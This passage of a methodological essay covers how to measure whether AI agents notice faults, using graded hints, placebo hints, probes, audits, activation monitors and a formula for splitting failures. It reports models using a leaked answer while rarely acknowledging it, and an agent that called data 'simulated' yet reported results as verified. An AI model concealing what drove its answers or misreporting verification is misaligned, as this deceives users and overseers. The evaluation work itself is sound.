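The evaluator can pad the lower rungs with harmless sentences until all versions are about the same length. Every hint should go in the same place and have the same tone. If rung 1 says "please check" and rung 2 says "you must read", a jump at rung 2 could come from the command rather than the pointer. Trinh and colleagues saw Codex respond strongly to blunt wording.

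A *placebo hint* is a true but irrelevant sentence that matches a real hint in length, tone and position. It helps separate the effect of a hint's content from the effect of adding any sentence at all. For rung 3, the placebo might be "The calendar tool is returning events in date order." Suppose the agent succeeds in 4 of 20 runs with no hint, 7 of 20 with the placebo and 15 of 20 with the real hint. The real hint's content then accounts for the rise from 7 to 15. The rise from 4 to 7 may come from adding any sentence about the calendar, or from chance.

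A placebo sentence about the calendar also draws attention to the calendar. This makes it a good comparison for the statement that the calendar's times are in UTC, since both mention the calendar. To find out whether mentioning the calendar is enough to help, the evaluator needs another placebo about something else, such as the mailbox.

In the control run, where the calendar correctly returns New York time, rungs 1 and 2 are still true, so any harm they cause is a real drawback of the reminder. Rung 3 would be false. An agent that believed it would subtract five hours from correct times, move the dentist's appointment to the early morning and book the call on top of it. That would test whether the agent verifies what its user tells it, which is a separate question. The placebo is therefore the better choice for the higher rungs in the control run.

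### Several wordings, fixed in advance

A single wording can be unusually clear or misleading, so the evaluator should write several for each rung, for example "The calendar tool is returning times in UTC" and "Times from the calendar are in UTC, not local time". With 20 runs, trying four wordings five times each tests the rung better than trying one wording 20 times. If one wording accounts for most of the successes, the jump in success rate may come more from its phrasing than from the information it gives.

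Paraphrases can drift in meaning, so they need checking too. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword users' replies for a test of personal assistants. The researchers limited the length of the rewordings, banned words that would give away the condition, and asked a separate model three times what each reply did. They kept a rewording only if all three answers matched the intended meaning. The same procedure would work for hints, with the separate model asked which rung each paraphrase belongs to.

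The evaluator should fix the rungs, wordings, number of runs and scoring rules before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding detail to a hint until the agent succeeds and then call that version "the fact". They must also decide beforehand whether an agent passes if it tells the user about the time zone and asks what to do. Trying out the wordings first is reasonable, provided the trial uses other tasks or another model.

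A ladder with seven rungs, four wordings per rung and five runs per wording takes 140 runs for one model on one task, before any placebos or controls. That gives each rung only 20 runs, so a difference of 30 percentage points between two rungs could be chance. An evaluator who can't do many runs would do better to use only rungs 0, 1, 4 and 6 and run each more often. The gap between rungs 0 and 4 still reflects noticing, the gap between 4 and 6 reflects execution, and rung 1 shows whether a simple reminder is enough.

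### Graded reminders for household robots

Tests of simulated household robots contain some of the clearest graded hints, though not complete ladders. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives agents chores in 161 simulated scenes containing 388 safety risks. Some risks become visible only as the agent works, such as a stain on a plate inside a closed cabinet. Others arise from the agent's own actions, such as a stove it has turned on.

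Each agent worked under three kinds of prompt. The first included a general reminder to consider hazards, which is rung 1. The second instructed the agent to list the risks and then plan around them, which guides its reasoning without giving it any facts about the scene. The third listed the safety conditions that the grader would check, such as whether the stove was off. This is roughly rung 5, because it specifies what the agent must achieve but not how.

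The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed, and the percentage that they completed while meeting every safety condition.

| Model | Completed: reminder | Completed: list risks | Completed: explicit goals | Safely: reminder | Safely: list risks | Safely: explicit goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 53.8 | 76.3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 56.3 | 83.8 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 66.3 |
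| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 33.8 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

Averaged over all models, listing risks raised the share of safety conditions the agents met by 9.3 points but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 9.4. For GPT-4o the two effects cancelled out, and it completed no more tasks safely than before. Four of the five models in the table did much better with explicit goals than with the reminder, while GPT-4o mini did worse.

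Lu and colleagues conclude that these agents' main weakness is recognising risks, since the stronger ones could deal with risks they had been told about. The results show that the stronger models could carry out most of the precautions, but they are less conclusive about noticing, because the prompts jump from rung 1 to rung 5. For example, one safety condition is to close cabinets after taking something out. An agent that leaves a cabinet open may have registered the open door but not thought of it as a hazard, or not known that this user cared. Explicit goals would fix either problem, as well as a failure to notice the door. A prompt that stated only "the cabinet door is open" would help to separate these cases, as would a run with no reminder, which the three prompts do not include.

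Another of their experiments comes closer to rung 2. Drawing boxes around every visible object that the agent could handle raised the share of risks it named before planning by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and from 47.8% to 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The boxes directed the agent's attention without marking any object as dangerous.

The choice of measure can also distort a comparison between rungs. Lu and colleagues' measure of precautions counts only the risks that an agent's own actions trigger, so an agent that makes little progress has few chances to fail. With explicit goals, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 100% on the precautions it should take before a risky step, but completed only 1.8% of its tasks.

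### A hint that helped with one hazard and hurt with another

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating rung 3. A simulated kitchen robot had to predict its next action at each step of a chore and remove any hazard first. The robot's prompt already included an example of removing a different kind of hazard. In a second condition, the robot also received a report from another copy of the same model, which had assessed the scene only for safety.

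For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the report raised the rate of fixing misused appliances from 0.7% to 71.1%, so the model could evidently choose the right action once it had the report. But a report of the same kind cut its rate of fixing fire hazards from 71.2% to 43.7%. Missed hazards probably don't explain the drop, because the model had identified 99.5% of the fire hazards when acting as a judge. The average across all six types of hazard rose from 19.7% to 32.5%, so the drop can't be seen from the average alone.

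Evaluators should break down a ladder's results by type of situation. Who writes the hint also matters, because a model's report may be false and so isn't equivalent to an evaluator's statement of fact. When acting as judges, nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the experimenters had placed none. A robot that sometimes ignores a model's report may therefore be behaving sensibly.

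### When more information improves only some measures

Chen and colleagues tested whether a personal assistant can tell what its user has agreed to. In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version of the conversation, and in another ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When an invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

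Two scores measure this. *Sensitivity* is the share of such pairs in which the assistant acts after agreement and asks after silence. *Selectivity* covers cases where the user set limits when agreeing, such as only for invitations from friends in a painting class. The assistant must act on an invitation inside the limit and ask about one outside it. As in *AgentAbstain*, a pair counts only if both decisions are right.

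The experimenters replaced the assistant's memory with three increasingly complete summaries. The "content" summary contained only the assistant's proposals. The "status" summary added whether the user had accepted them, which is the decisive fact, so this summary corresponds to rung 3. The "policy" summary also explained how to act on each status, which corresponds to rung 5.

| Condition | Qwen: sensitivity | Qwen: selectivity | DeepSeek: sensitivity | DeepSeek: selectivity |
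|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Content and status | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Content, status and policy | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Status raised sensitivity and selectivity for both Qwen and DeepSeek, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero. Policy raised Qwen's sensitivity but lowered its selectivity, and it lowered both scores for DeepSeek. With Policy, DeepSeek carried out fewer proposals that the user had ignored, so its sensitivity could fall only if it did worse after the user had agreed. The guidance therefore probably made it ask too often.

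The drops after the policy is added are small, between 0.04 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval for the effect of status on Qwen's sensitivity runs from 0.13 to 0.39, which is wide enough that chance could explain any one of the drops. It is safer to conclude that telling the models how to respond did not consistently help than that it did harm. Even with the policy, both models failed on most pairs.

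Stating the status outright worked much better than leaving it in months of dialogue. When the assistants had the complete conversations, including the user's replies, sensitivity was only 0.14 for Qwen and 0.07 for DeepSeek. More reasoning did not make up for a missing status either. In a separate comparison, turning on DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised sensitivity from 0.04 to 0.07 with content alone, but from 0.43 to 0.73 with status. Reasoning apparently helped DeepSeek apply the status once it was stated.

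Giving an agent content without its status can make mistakes more likely. Chen and colleagues added the assistant's past proposals to several existing memory systems without saying whether the user had accepted them. With one system, Mem0, the rate at which Qwen carried out ignored proposals rose from 26% to 53%. Adding each proposal's status lowered the rate to 29%. The extra information was accurate, but it left out that the user hadn't accepted the proposals, which should have stopped the assistant. A badly chosen rung 2 in the calendar task could have the same effect. For example, "Look at Thursday's calendar before you book" would send the agent back to the faulty times and give it another reason to trust them.

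## Measuring noticing without giving hints

A hint can help an agent with more than noticing, so an evaluator can instead let the agent work without hints and look for signs that it has noticed.

In the calendar task, if an agent reads the dentist's email and then queries the calendar again, the second query suggests doubt. The agent may also express doubt in writing by remarking that the two sources give different times. If it does neither, the evaluator can still ask it when the appointment is. All three kinds of evidence have gaps, and collecting them can change the run.

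| Evidence | What it misses | How it can disturb the run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Noticing that leads to no action | Not at all, if the evaluator only reads the log |
| Written comments | Anything the agent notices but does not mention | An instruction to comment on problems is also a reminder to look for them |
| Answers to probes | Anything the questions do not cover | The question can reveal the problem, and it stays in the agent's context |

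### What the agent does and what it writes

The best evidence that an agent has noticed a problem is an action that makes little sense unless it doubts its information, such as looking up the calendar's time zone. The evaluator should list these actions before the runs begin and count them in control runs too, because some agents query everything twice.

An evaluation can score an agent's actions and comments together. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of hallucinations in agents, includes a rubric for cases where the agent's last action had no effect. An agent gets 2 points if it recognises this in its reasoning and adjusts, 1 point if it adjusts without mentioning the problem, and 0 if it continues as though the action had worked, so silent noticing earns some credit.

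However, the rubric accepts a retry as an appropriate adjustment, so an agent stuck in a loop could earn a point for repeating itself. It also has no clear score for an agent that mentions the problem and then ignores it, which is the case evaluators most need to distinguish from a failure to notice. Two yes-or-no scores, one for whether the agent mentions the problem and one for whether it adjusts, would distinguish all four combinations.

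### Loud and quiet failures

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) scored noticing, replanning and recovery separately. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. Kraishan put a layer of software between the agent and its tools that could inject one fault per run:

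- **Timeout:** the call fails with a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the call fails because the tool is no longer available.
- **Renamed parameter:** the call fails with an error about an unknown argument.
- **Wrong value:** the call succeeds, but the result is false. A number is off by 20% to 60%, an item is missing from a list, or a field has different content.

The agent receives an error message for each of the first three faults. A wrong value produces no error message and has the right format, so only its content could make the agent suspicious.

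The experiment tested six models, a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model tried every task twice with each fault and twice with none. The two Claude models then repeated everything with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920 trials. In 226 of these, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

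Another language model scored noticing by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The scoring model was not told whether there had been a fault. The agent counted as replanning if its next action differed from the one that had failed, and as recovering if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same agent model.

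| Condition | Noticed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

In the first row, 26.8% is the false-alarm rate, and 63.3% is how often two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that 63.3% baseline.

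Agents noticed 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of wrong values. They noticed about the same share of each type of loud fault, although each type calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages rather than to the content a tool returns. The comparison between timeouts and wrong values supports this best, because both typically occurred at the same point in the run.

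Agents missed 41% of the wrong values, but not all of these misses were lapses of attention. Kraishan confirmed that the fault changed the value and kept its type, but a share price that is off by 20% may contradict nothing else the agent can see, so a careful person might miss it too. The judge also saw only the agent's next remark, so an agent that caught the error three steps later counts as having missed it.

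The recovery score misses a different kind of failure because it compares only the state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user hasn't changed the environment, so it may count as recovered.

The noticing scores depend on the judge, so Kraishan checked its labels by coding 100 trials by hand. At first, Kraishan and the judge used three categories: no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing an anomaly but explaining it away. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.47. (Kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree.) With the categories reduced to "treated as a problem" or not, they agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded, for a kappa of 0.69. This is enough to support a 32-point gap but not a difference of a few points. The reduced categories also no longer distinguish agents that didn't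 react from those that explained the anomaly away, which is a useful distinction because the latter registered the evidence but misinterpreted it.

### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

An agent's *hit rate* is the share of faulty runs in which it reports a problem, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of fault-free runs in which it does so. An agent can raise its hit rate just by reporting problems more often, but its false-alarm rate will also rise. A hit rate of 58.8% therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate of 26.8%.

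*D-prime* (written d′) combines the two rates into one measure of how well the agent tells faulty results from sound ones. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. Suppose every tool result gives the agent some impression that something is wrong, and faulty results give a stronger impression on average. The agent reports a problem whenever the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, but does not make the agent better at telling the two kinds of result apart.

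D-prime is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound results, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, it can be calculated from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. An agent that reports a problem equally often whether or not there is a fault has a d-prime of 0.

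One agent might report a problem in 70% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones, and another in 90% and 50%. The second catches more faults but is worse at telling faulty runs from sound ones, with a d-prime of 1.28 against 1.81 for the first.

Applied to Kraishan's figures, the formula gives:

$$d'_{\text{quiet}} = z(0.588) - z(0.268) = 0.22 - (-0.62) = 0.84$$

$$d'_{\text{loud}} = z(0.913) - z(0.268) = 1.36 - (-0.62) = 1.98$$

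These two d-prime values are only illustrative, because Kraishan doesn't report d-prime and the rates pool six models and 24 tasks that may differ in threshold and difficulty. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 17.8% to 36.5%, and it comes from the middle of fault-free runs, whereas most faults occurred earlier. An error in the false-alarm rate would shift both values equally, so the gap of 1.14 between them depends only on the hit rates.

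For a single agent with 20 runs per condition, a hit rate of 100% would make d-prime infinite. The usual fix is to add half a hit and one trial before dividing, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The same adjustment applies to false alarms.

### Reasoning models and a reminder to check

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the ordinary model from its family on the same tasks and faults. Over 450 pairs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates differed by only 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen had the largest drop in noticing, at 16.6 points. DeepSeek's drop was 4.0 points, which could also be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps the model check a result.

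The scoring allows another explanation, because an agent that recognises a fault and tries something else without comment also scores low on noticing and high on replanning. The replanning score is also hard to interpret for quiet faults. An agent that believes a wrong value and moves on to its next step counts as having replanned, since it has taken a different action. An agent that sensibly repeats the same call after a timeout does not count as having replanned.

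The extra instruction in the repeated Claude trials told the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This instruction is close to rung 1 of a hint ladder, and it had no clear effect. Noticing rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both within the range expected by chance, and the share of quiet faults noticed fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

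In an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, a short warning helped models detect silent tool errors. Kraishan points out that those models were asked to judge a single result, while the models in the later experiment had to spot the anomaly in the middle of a longer task. The later experiment also tested only one instruction on two related models, so it can't show that reminders never work.

### Freezing a pilot and copying an agent

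Kraishan's judge could credit only what an agent volunteered, whereas an evaluator using a probe asks for the information. The best-known probe for people is Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation and asks factual questions about it. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight simulator stopped at six set points for up to five minutes each. At each stop, participants turned away from the displays and answered four to eight questions on paper, for a total of 38. The questions covered perception, comprehension and projection, and the score was the number of correct answers.

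*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, though the reviews raised concerns about how easy it is to use. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* notes the practical problem that the experimenter must know what will happen to write the questions. Evaluators of agents usually do know, because they planted the fault.

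According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT is more sensitive when the questions come at random moments than when they all come at the end. But stopping a person midway to ask questions interrupts the work and shows them what the experimenter considers important. A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, asks questions without pausing the work, but the questions still reveal what the experimenter considers important.

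An agent's evaluator can avoid both problems by copying the run. For the calendar task, the steps would be:

1. Choose a step in advance, for example just after the agent has received both the calendar and the dentist's email.
2. Save everything in the agent's context at that step.
3. Give a copy one question, with its tools switched off, and record the answer.
4. Let the original run continue without the question.
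5. Use a fresh copy for every question, and do the same with control runs.

The original never sees the question, so the question can't affect its later behavior. Using a separate copy for each question also prevents one question from giving away the answer to the next. The evaluator can repeat a question many times to see how consistent the answers are.

The questions can still mislead the evaluator. "What should you bear in mind when booking this call?" reveals almost nothing, but an agent might leave out something it knows. "When is the dentist's appointment?" is more direct and still neutral. "Are the calendar's times correct?" prompts the copy to look for an error it hadn't considered. Suppose 14 of 20 copies say the times are wrong, but so do 9 of 20 copies from control runs, where the times are right. D-prime is only 0.65, and the question itself probably caused the suspicion behind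 many of the apparent detections.

In SAGAT, the pilots could not see their displays when they answered, but a copied agent still has the email and the calendar in its context. A correct answer therefore shows that the agent can work out the fact when asked, not that it had already done so. The evaluator can require an immediate short answer to leave less room for fresh reasoning, and can question a copy made before the agent opened the email to see how often it would guess correctly. A copy may also lack part of the original agent's thinking if the model's provider does not release its private reasoning.

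If the copies give the dentist's time correctly and the original still books the call over the appointment, the agent could recall the time but did not use it when booking. Likewise, some of Gick and Holyoak's students could recall the fortress story but did not apply it to the tumour problem.

### Task2Quiz: questions after the run

The closest published agent experiment appears to be in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Task2Quiz, gives an agent a set of tasks in a text-based game and then a quiz about the game's world. The benchmark has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The questions cover where objects are, which rooms connect, what direction one room is from another, which key fits a lock, and whether a door or container is locked or open.

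A program generates the answers from the game's data and the log of the run. It treats a question as answerable only if the agent had the chance to learn the answer. For example, the agent can't be expected to know that an apple is in the kitchen if it never went there. This separates whether the agent encountered the evidence from what it did with it.

Success at the tasks was a poor guide to quiz scores. These are the results without a separate memory system:

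| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen completed about half as many tasks as the others but did best on the quiz. GLM-4.6's success rate fell from 100% on the easiest worlds as worlds became larger, while its quiz scores stayed fairly steady. Situation awareness and task performance are not closely related in people either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

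Qwen's lead may not mean that it understood the worlds better. The quiz score is the share of all questions answered correctly, including questions about things the agent had no chance to learn. The scoring formula implies that the correct answer to those questions is that the agent cannot know. If so, an agent that explores little can score well by saying it doesn't know.

The answerability rule complicates the paper's explanation of low scores. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.5% of questions about location but only 35.9% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent learns by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to a lack of exploration. But the rule was meant to prevent poor exploration from lowering the score, so some of these errors may be guesses about things the agent should have said it didn't know.

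The quiz also measures general knowledge of a world, which is broader than noticing one fact that matters for the task. An agent may know that a box is locked without realising that this rules out its plan.

### Audits of failed runs

Evaluators can also read the full logs of failed runs and look for where the agent overlooked something. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one input per task: the user's request, the written procedures, information carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. They removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or replaced something with a falsehood. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and every model did worse on both.

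They then audited all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27, it never wrote that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed passing doubt. In the remaining case, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It did not suggest in any of the 30 cases that its inputs had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and build on it.

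Some of these agents may have had nothing false to notice, because irrelevant additions can distract an agent without being false. Each version of a task also ran only once, and Kraishan's fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, so some of the 30 failures might have happened without the alteration.

Another result from Xu and colleagues agrees with the contrast between loud and quiet faults. Giving a tool a false description, which causes no error message, lowered the success of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 points. Removing a tool, which is obvious, lowered it by only 5.3 points. Each fault had only 19 cases, and the mix of tasks differed between the two.

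*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 68 of them (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent wrote that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

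Those 19 runs are the clearest evidence in either audit that agents can notice a contradiction without responding to it. The 41 are ambiguous, since an agent that said nothing may or may not have noticed the contradiction.

In 29 runs, an agent, tool or checker explicitly flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent noticed that its work was going badly but not why, so it made a new plan based on the same false belief and the problem came back in another form.

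Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, for annotation and report no check of its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. They did compare where Claude placed the origin of each error with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step in 59% of 88 runs, although the earliest error and the decisive one are not necessarily the same.

Audits of failed runs can show how agents fail, but not how often noticing leads to success. Suppose an agent notices the fault in 60 of 100 runs and succeeds in 54 of those, but succeeds in only 4 of the other 40. An auditor who reads only the 42 failures will see that the agent noticed the fault in 6 of them, or 14%, and failed each time. The auditor could conclude that the agent rarely notices faults and that noticing is useless, even though the agent succeeded in 90% of the runs where it noticed and 10%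 of the runs where it didn't. To estimate the value of noticing, evaluators have to code the successful runs in the same way. Kraishan did this and found that recovery was no more common after noticing when all faults were pooled.

### Noticing without saying so

Like the people in Maier's string experiment, language models can use a hint without mentioning it. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mathematics and logic problems, with or without a line that revealed the answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a respected professor, while others presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete. The models had to show their reasoning, and another model judged whether they had acknowledged the hint.

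On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o answered 17.5% correctly without a hint and 47.9% when given the professor's answer. It acknowledged the hint in only 4.2% of its responses. The extra correct answers make up about 30% of all responses, so at most about one in seven of them could have included an acknowledgement. When GPT-4o was given the "restricted" answer, its accuracy rose to 70.8%, and it acknowledged the hint in 3.1% of responses.

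The models acknowledged hints more often when the hints took some work to use. When the professor's hint was an arithmetic expression rather than a finished answer, Gemini acknowledged it in 78% of its responses to AIME problems, compared with none for the finished answer. GPT-4o's rate rose only to 14%. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a fixed correction to written reasoning, because how often models fail to mention information varies with the model and the kind of information.

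This result comes from older models answering single questions, and a model might have reason not to mention a leaked answer, whereas an agent usually has no reason to hide a faulty calendar. But the result makes it unsafe to treat silence as proof that an agent didn't notice a fault. Some of the gap between loud and quiet faults may also reflect what agents say rather than what they notice, since an agent may find it as natural to correct an odd value without comment as to mention an error message.

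### Reading internal activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes its input. They might reveal noticing that doesn't appear in the agent's words or actions. Recording them doesn't interrupt the run or add anything to the agent's context, so it resembles the brain and eye measurements that researchers use with people.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used activations to detect failed runs in a simulated customer-service benchmark. They recorded the activations just before each action and used successful runs to define what was normal. Their monitor scored each run by the step whose activations were furthest from normal.

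AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores based on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps in each run and 0.551 for a measure based on the transcript's text. A language model asked whether the run had succeeded reached 0.433, no better than guessing. For failures without any tool error, the AUROC for the activations fell to 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720.

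These scores show that activations contain some information about failure that is hard to find in the text. They do not measure noticing, because an unusual internal state could mean that the agent has recognised a problem, that it is confused, or that the task is unfamiliar.

To study noticing itself, an evaluator could train a simple classifier to distinguish the activations in informed runs from those in control runs, then apply it to unaided runs. If the classifier labels an unaided run as informed but the agent never mentions the fault, the agent may have noticed it without saying so. The classifier could have learned to recognize the words of the hint instead, so the evaluator needs to test it on differently worded hints and on kinds of fault absent from its training data. Passing these tests would show only that the model represents the fault. To learn whether the model uses that representation,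 the evaluator would have to alter the activations and check whether the agent's behavior changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

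## Calculating how much failure comes from not noticing

By comparing an agent's success rates in unaided and informed runs, evaluators can estimate how often it notices a situation without observing the noticing itself. The calculation uses three quantities:

- *n* is the chance that the agent notices the situation unaided.
- *e* is its chance of success once it has noticed.
- *g* is its chance of success when it has not noticed, for instance because it guesses well or recounts everything out of habit.

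An unaided run can succeed in two ways. Either the agent notices and then succeeds, or it doesn't notice and succeeds anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives the unaided success rate, *S*₀:

$$S_0 = ne + (1-n)g$$

Now suppose that the hint makes the agent notice every time and has no other effect. The informed success rate, *S*₁, is then simply *e*. Putting *S*₁ in place of *e* and solving for *n* gives:

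$$n = \frac{S_0 - g}{S_1 - g}$$

The evaluator gets *S*₀ and *S*₁ from the runs. The evaluator can estimate *g* by deleting the evidence but leaving the fault in place, as in a leak test, so that the agent has nothing to notice. In the brake-pad task, *g* should be close to zero, because an agent that believes the figure of 4,000 will not order anything.

A small error in *g* can greatly change the estimate of *n*. With *S*₀ = 0.20 and *S*₁ = 0.80, the formula gives *n* = 0.25 if *g* is zero but 0.14 if *g* is 0.10. The formula also becomes useless when *S*₁ is close to *g*, because if an agent fails with or without the hint, its results provide almost no information about how often it notices.

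Both success rates must be for single attempts. *HiL-Bench*, for example, passes an agent if any of three attempts succeeds. Under that rule, the 20% and 80% success rates would rise to 49% and 99% if attempts were independent, and the formula would give *n* = 0.49 for the same agent.

### Dividing up the failures

If *S*₀ = 0.20, *S*₁ = 0.80 and *g* = 0, then *n* = 0.25. Out of 100 unaided runs, the agent notices the situation in 25 and succeeds in 80% of those. It fails in the other 75, but would have succeeded in 80% of them if it had noticed.

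| What happens in the unaided run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Notices and succeeds | 20 |
| Notices and fails | 5 |
| Does not notice, but would have succeeded if it had | 60 |
| Does not notice, and would have failed anyway | 15 |

A perfect alarm would prevent only 60 of the 75 failures in which the agent didn't notice the problem. In the other 15 runs, the agent would see the alarm and then fail at the response. An evaluator could truthfully report that "75 of 80 failures are failures to notice", but a developer who reads this will expect a perfect alarm to prevent all 75.

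The sentence also makes execution look less important than it is. Perfecting the agent's execution alone would prevent only 5 failures, but it would prevent 20 once the alarm is in place. The 15 runs in the last row need both fixes, so any rule for assigning them to one cause is arbitrary. It is better to report all three kinds of failure separately.

The figure of 60 is the most reliable of the three because it is the difference between the informed and unaided success rates and doesn't depend on the estimate of *n*. The split of the remaining 20 failures into 5 and 15 depends on *n* and also assumes that the agent executes equally well in the runs where it notices unaided and the runs where it doesn't. The agent might instead notice only in easy runs and always succeed in those. The two success rates would be the same, but *n* would be 0.20, no failures would follow noticing, and 20 runs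 would have failed anyway.

### A hint that also helps with execution

If the hint leaks part of the response, *S*₁ may no longer equal the agent's ordinary *e*. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time after noticing on its own, but the hint raises this to 80%. The unaided and informed success rates are still 0.20 and 0.80, so the formula still gives *n* = 0.25, but the true value is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40.

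| Failures per 100 unaided runs | Formula | True |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and fails | 5 | 20 |
| Noticing alone would have rescued it | 60 | 30 |
| Would have failed anyway | 15 | 30 |

An alarm that only made the agent notice the problem would raise its success rate to 50%. The other 30 points of the informed score come from leaked help. Because the formula attributes those points to noticing, it doubles the estimate of how many failures an alarm would prevent and hides most of the agent's trouble with execution.

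The estimate of *n* is also too high if the hint sometimes fails to make the agent notice. If the agent notices in only 80% of informed runs and *g* is zero, *S*₁ is 0.8*e*, so the formula overstates *n* by a quarter.

### Averaging over unlike tasks

Even a perfect hint can give the wrong average. Suppose that in half of the tasks the agent notices 50% of the time and always succeeds afterwards. In the other half it never notices, but would succeed 60% of the time if it did. With *g* = 0, the results are:

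| Tasks | *n* | *e* | Unaided success | Informed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second half | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The average of *n* is 0.25, but dividing the pooled success rates gives 0.25/0.80 = 0.31. Pooling gives more weight to tasks with a high *e*, so it overstates noticing if the agent notices more often in tasks it executes well. Swapping the two values of *e* would lower the pooled estimate to 0.19.

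One remedy is to calculate *n* for each task and average the results, but this needs many runs per task and can't include tasks that the agent never completes when informed. The evaluator can also report the pooled figure, as long as they state what it means. Out of the runs that would succeed with the hint, it is the share in which the agent noticed unaided. This may be the more useful number for someone deciding whether to build an alarm.

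A hurdle model, an old idea in statistics, splits a score into a first step and what follows it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses one to separate whether a run clears a basic hurdle from how well it scores afterwards. The paper warns that keeping only the runs that clear the hurdle selects them by their outcome, which can bias estimates of how much scores vary, so it reports results with and without the failed runs. The same caution applies to studying execution only in runs where the agent noticed.

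### Comparing runs that noticed with runs that did not

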